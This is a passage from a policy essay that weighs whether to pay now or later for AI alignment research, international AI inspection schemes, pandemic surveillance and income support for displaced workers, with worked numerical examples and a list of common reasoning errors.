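Broome and Foley's plan depends on moving real resources from one use to another, and some move more easily than others. A builder can switch from an office block to a secure data centre, but she can't become an experienced AI safety researcher by next spring. If there are 1,000 such researchers and a government doubles the money for hiring them, their salaries may double while the amount of work hardly changes. Later people would then inherit less capital because the money had gone to higher salaries for present researchers.

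Higher salaries can still attract people who already have the right skills, especially from teams that make AI systems more capable. Borrowed money can also pay for computers, test facilities, training and automated researchers. Debt removes the need to wait for the wealth, but the safeguard still takes time to develop.

A large loan would also compete with the AI industry for savings. According to CNA, companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. The US government's deficit was already heading for about 6% of GDP, and borrowing another 1% of GDP for a safeguard would raise it to about 7%. If the loan took money that would otherwise have built data centres, it might slow the AI boom slightly and perhaps delay the danger.

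### Shares, donations and windfall promises

People who own AI companies can spend future wealth now without involving taxpayers.

| Source of money | When it is available | Who ends up paying |
|---|---|---|
| Government debt | Soon after the legislature agrees | Later people, who inherit less capital |
| Selling shares | As soon as someone buys them | The sellers, who give up future profits |
| Donations from AI wealth | When the owners sell shares and choose to give | The donors |
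| Windfall commitments | After profits pass a very high threshold | The company's shareholders |

The price of a share includes the profits that investors expect, so a company that sells shares gets some of its future wealth today. For example, if Anthropic spent 5% of the proceeds from its $81.3 billion share sale on safeguards, that would provide about $4 billion, probably before any boom. Unlike a bond, a share doesn't require a fixed repayment, so if the boom never comes, the buyers lose money and nobody has to raise taxes to repay them.

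Companies may have already committed much of their future wealth to data centres, leaving less to pay for protection. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about twice as much in 2026. They warn that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match.

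Donations can come just as early, but only if the donors raise the cash early. The pledge by Anthropic's founders, for example, isn't binding and has no date. Waiting could make the donation larger if the shares rise as AI improves. But Chow and colleagues point out that expectations of AI that might cause extinction lower the value of shares, so the donation might shrink just as investors start to take the danger seriously. A donor who wants to pay for early protection has good reason to sell some shares now or borrow against them.

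A windfall commitment is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. If the threshold were 1% of world GDP, the company would pay nothing until the boom was well under way, since even the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is less than a tenth of that. The money could still help share the benefits of AI or reduce dangers that continue for decades, but it would come too late for the first dangerous system.

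Selling the promise in advance might not raise much either. In the model behind the table, with a 10% chance of a boom, the right to 1% of US GDP after the boom would sell for only about $1.4 billion today, even though it would pay about $117 trillion if the boom came. The buyers expect to be rich in a boom anyway, so they don't value the extra money much. People who expected the boom to leave them behind would pay far more, which may be one reason AI shares are so expensive. A company that wants to help before the danger arrives would therefore probably do more good by selling ordinary shares than by promising a windfall.

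## Four decisions worked through, and the mistakes to watch for

A government that can raise money still has to decide which protections to buy before the boom and which to leave until later. The four measures below get different verdicts, although AI adds to the danger in every case. As in the earlier timeline example, the government decides at the start of 2027 and has much more to spend from the start of 2034. The numbers are invented unless a source is given, and η is 1.5 and ρ is 0 throughout.

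| | Alignment research | Inspection scheme | Disease surveillance | Income support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the harm could come | 2028 to 2036 | 2030 to 2042 | Any year | Mostly from the early 2030s |
| Lead time | 3 years | 8 years | 2 years | Months, once a law exists |
| Type of danger | Transition | Some of each | Continuing | Continuing |
| Could later wealth repair the loss? | Probably not | Probably not | Only the economic part | Mostly |
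| Gain from waiting | Small for the hardest work | Better equipment, if someone develops it | Cheaper and better tests | A much lighter burden on taxpayers |
| Who pays | AI companies | Governments | Governments | Owners of AI companies, through taxes |
| Verdict | Pay now | Start the slow parts now | Pay now and expand with wealth | Mostly defer, but help people harmed early |

### Aligning the first systems that can automate AI research

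Suppose the first AI system that can do AI research without people is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2028 to the start of 2036. A research programme that begins now needs three years to produce methods that developers can use. The methods will be ready in time if the system arrives in the last six of those eight years, which has a 75% chance of happening.

Waiting for wealth would usually fail, because this system would probably start the boom itself. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that ordinary AI makes people rich at least three years before the system arrives. Under the m(1 − s) rule, adjusted for early work that comes too late, later research would have to be more than 7.5 times as effective as research done now (0.75/0.10) to justify waiting.

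Developers can already use cheap automated agents to fix failures that researchers can measure. Money is scarcer for work these agents can't yet do reliably, such as judging whether a new system can be trusted with research. Even if later work of this kind is three times as effective, deferring it achieves only 40% as much as paying for it now.

The programme in this example costs $3 billion over three years. If an American life is valued at $10 million, the programme is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.9 in a million. If the first such system had a 5% chance of killing everyone, the programme would only have to remove about 1/40,000 of that risk in the cases where it was ready in time. Even for a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.05%, it would only have to remove about 1/400.

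The US government spends far less than this. Its main agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, according to Lee and Hedlin's commentary on the US–China incident channel, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. A programme costing $1 billion a year would be 67 times the size of that budget, so it would have to grow gradually. AI companies could pay for it by selling shares, since the whole $3 billion is less than 4% of what Anthropic raised in November.

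In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they think it less clear how much such automation would speed up AI or whether it would pose severe risks.

If later work is three times as effective, waiting becomes the better choice once there is more than a 25% chance that people get rich at least three years before the system arrives. Someone who expects a decade of steady gains from ordinary AI could reasonably put the chance that high. They should probably still fund some of the research now because of diminishing returns.

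### An inspection scheme that takes years to build

Suppose several countries want inspectors to check that nobody is secretly training dangerous AI systems. Research, negotiation and inspector training take six years, and installing the equipment takes another two. The danger is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2030 to the start of 2042.

| Plan | Scheme works from | Chance that it is too late |
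|---|---|---|
| Leave everything until 2034 | 2042 | 100% |
| Prepare now and install from 2034 | 2036 | 50% |
| Build everything now | 2035 | 42% |

If the third plan were possible, the extra eight percentage points would probably be worth the money, but nobody can carry it out at the moment. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* reports that in September 2026, 22 political leaders called for the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance with AI rules. The United States and China did not sign the call. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that in November, Donald Trump told other Pacific leaders that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

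The US and Chinese governments have agreed on much less than inspection. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* expect the planned channel to carry warnings about serious incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So 2034 in the table is best read as the date when governments become willing to pay, which could be before or after they become rich.

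The eight-year figure is not pessimistic by historical standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, agreed on its inspection model thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

Some of the preparation could start without a treaty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check what a country does with thousands of AI chips:

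- Three rely on people: protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat.
- Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A country could probably get around these until researchers make substantial progress.

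The equipment will improve while we wait only if somebody does that research. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a dedicated project at an American national laboratory, partly so that governments keep the option of agreeing to delay advanced AI. The preparation therefore has quasi-option value even if governments never use it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. If that cut the preparation from six years to three, leaving everything until 2034 would still be too late in 75% of cases, down from 100%, so starting now would still be better.

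The scheme would also have to respond faster the longer the pause lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which the leading country stops and its rival might secretly continue. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time the rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. If the leader needed eight months to respond to an alarm, it would be safe for the first year but not by the end of the second.

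The verdict changes if the danger could not arrive before 2042, because governments could then wait until 2034 to start the whole scheme and still have it working in time.

### Disease surveillance against a continuing danger

Surveillance means testing sewage, travellers and hospital patients to find new diseases early. The danger it addresses exists every year. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) estimates yearly risks using forecasts from a tournament that asked about pandemics killing more than 1% of humanity.

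| Yearly risk, 2030 to 2050 | Engineered pathogen | Natural or other pathogen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with good records on short-term forecasts) | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| Specialists | 0.35% | 0.21% | 0.56% |

The gap between the two groups is large, and only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity. The example uses the lower total.

Suppose the danger stays constant for 30 years. Surveillance bought now works from 2029, and a better version bought in 2034 works from 2036, so 30% of the danger comes before the later version is ready. If the government could buy only one, waiting would be better if the later version were more than 1.33 times as effective per dollar. Cheaper genetic sequencing alone might improve it that much.

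But the government doesn't have to choose, because it can run a modest system now and improve it later. The modest system only has to be worth its own yearly cost:

1. A pandemic that killed 2% of Americans would kill about 6.8 million people.
2. At a risk of 0.12% a year, that is about 8,200 expected deaths a year.
3. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is about $82 billion a year.
4. If surveillance prevents 5% of it, the benefit is about $4.1 billion a year.
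5. The system costs $2 billion a year, or about $6 per American, so it is worth buying.

Half of the superforecasters' total comes from pathogens that nobody engineered, so the money would do some good even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. The government could also close the system if it performed badly, losing little beyond what it had already spent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that richer societies also tend to invest more in safety. If officials came to value a life at $40 million, the same 5% reduction would be worth more than $16 billion a year, enough to justify a much larger system.

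The decision depends on how well early warning works. If the modest system prevented less than about 2.5% of the expected deaths, it would cost more than it was worth, and the government should wait for a better one. With the specialists' figures, the break-even point is about 0.5%.

### Income support for displaced workers

The richer-descendants argument works best for harms like lost wages, because the loss builds up over years and money can make up for most of it. Economists say AI has not yet caused major job losses across the workforce, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, and most AI-related layoffs have been in the technology industry.

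Suppose 300,000 workers lose their jobs to AI before 2034 and 5 million lose them soon afterwards, and each needs $20,000. The early group needs $6 billion and the later group $100 billion. Should the government start saving the $100 billion now?

To pay a dollar at the start of 2034, a government could collect 81 cents today and invest it at a real return of 3%, or it could collect the dollar in 2034. If four years of the boom have made taxpayers 3.3 times as rich by then, a dollar will matter about a sixth as much to their wellbeing as it does today (3.3^1.5 ≈ 6). Collecting the dollar in 2034 would then reduce their wellbeing about as much as collecting 17 cents today, rather than 81.

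This assumes that the people paying the tax are the ones who got richer. If their incomes grew by less than 2% a year, ηg would be lower than the 3% return, and saving in advance would be better. Real hourly pay is growing by only about 1% a year, so a later tax on ordinary wages might fail this test, though a tax on AI profits would probably pass. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most income to go to the owners of capital and land if labour's share shrinks a lot and governments don't redistribute.

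Several bills in Congress would raise money this way. CBS News reports that one includes a 50% tax on excess profits in the AI industry. Another would tax AI companies on how much text and data their systems process, at a rate that rises with unemployment. This second tax would raise the most money when workers need it, provided AI companies are doing well when unemployment rises.

Workers who lose their jobs in 2028 can't pay that year's rent with money from 2034, and a later payment won't fully make up for a lost home or untreated illness. Someone living on half her usual income gets about 2.8 times as much benefit from a dollar as she would on her full income (2^1.5). Helping her immediately is therefore worthwhile even if today's taxpayers have to pay.

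A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would extend unemployment benefits from the current standard maximum of 26 weeks to 52 when unemployment reaches 8.5%. This kind of trigger is a good way to defer the expense, since the law is ready and the money is spent only if people need it. But it would miss a small group of workers who lose their jobs early. In a workforce of about 170 million, 300,000 lost jobs add less than 0.2 percentage points to unemployment, so these workers would need help that doesn't depend on the national rate. The bill also offers education and retraining to people displaced by AI.

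Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about job losses is no excuse for failing to enact policies that can help workers today. That is a good reason to pass the law and help the early group now, but a weaker reason to start collecting the $100 billion.

### How the common mistakes show in an argument

People who discount a catastrophe as if it were lost income usually add deaths and lost output together and apply one discount rate to the total. In the pandemic example, the expected loss was about $82 billion a year. Twenty years into a boom, a discount factor of 1/8,100 would reduce that to about $10 million, the value officials now put on a single American life, even though about 8,200 people would still be expected to die each year. People who want early protection make the opposite mistake when they treat lost wages as if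 no later payment could replace them.

People who call every AI harm a one-time event tend to say that it will be too late once the technology is out, and give no yearly risk. In the pandemic example, this would make later surveillance look worthless, even though 70% of the danger comes after the better version is ready. Supporters of deferral sometimes make the opposite mistake and spread a transition risk over decades. If they spread the danger from the first research system evenly over 30 years, a safeguard that worked from 2036 would seem to cover 70% of it, but it would cover none because, in the example, the system has always arrived by then.

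Another mistake is to show that a protection can't be bought later and then assume that it can be bought now. People who make this mistake describe the disaster in detail but say little about what the first year's money would buy. Inspections are the clearest example. Nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Other nuclear practices are easier to apply to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registries, physical inspection and power monitoring highly for use in a treaty, because they resemble what the IAEA already does. A sensible budget would pay for those tools and for research on the ones that don't exist yet.

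Arguments about paying for AI safety often cite GDP or a company's value instead of a budget, and so count wealth that its owners won't spend on safety. By Lee and Hedlin's figures, American developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers released one. But the British government's AI Security Institute has a budget of nearly $90 million a year, about six times that of its American counterpart, even though the United States has far more AI wealth. Anyone who expects rich descendants to pay for safety should explain why they would behave differently, and anyone who expects AI companies to pay now should explain what would make them do so.

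Advocates of early action often leave out of their estimates the chance that the work is misdirected or harmful. Suppose the alignment programme has a 70% chance of cutting the danger by 2% and a 30% chance of raising it, perhaps because developers trust a method that doesn't work. If the increase would be 1%, the programme still helps on average. If it would be 5%, the programme does slightly more harm than good on average, so it isn't worth funding even at a low price.

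In Clancy's example from science funding, a philanthropist makes scientific institutions more effective, and the faster progress helps terrorists design a virus before anyone has built the defences. In his preferred model, faster science is still worthwhile unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.12% of people a year, and he thinks the forecasts imply 0.002% to 0.04%. The answer becomes much less clear once he includes extinction, because the specialists' estimate of that risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'.

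Baker and colleagues warn that inspections could also expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. Fist and colleagues therefore look for measures that impose little burden or bring clear benefits even if the danger proves unlikely, without creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

The last mistake is to assume that there is only one chance left. People make it when they set deadlines without explaining them, for example by claiming that the next summit is the final opportunity for a treaty. If there are three independent chances to reach an agreement, each with a 30% probability of success, missing the first lowers the overall probability from 66% to 51%. That is a serious loss, but it doesn't justify accepting a bad agreement.

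Arms control has often had more than one chance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons had a 15-year limit and allowed either side to leave with six months' notice. Two more treaties followed, and the two sides renewed the second, New START, shortly before it was due to expire, though Russia later suspended its participation. Similarly, American opposition to AI inspections in 2026 may not be final. But later chances can be worse. In the model of a pause, the rival's catch-up time more than halved in two years.
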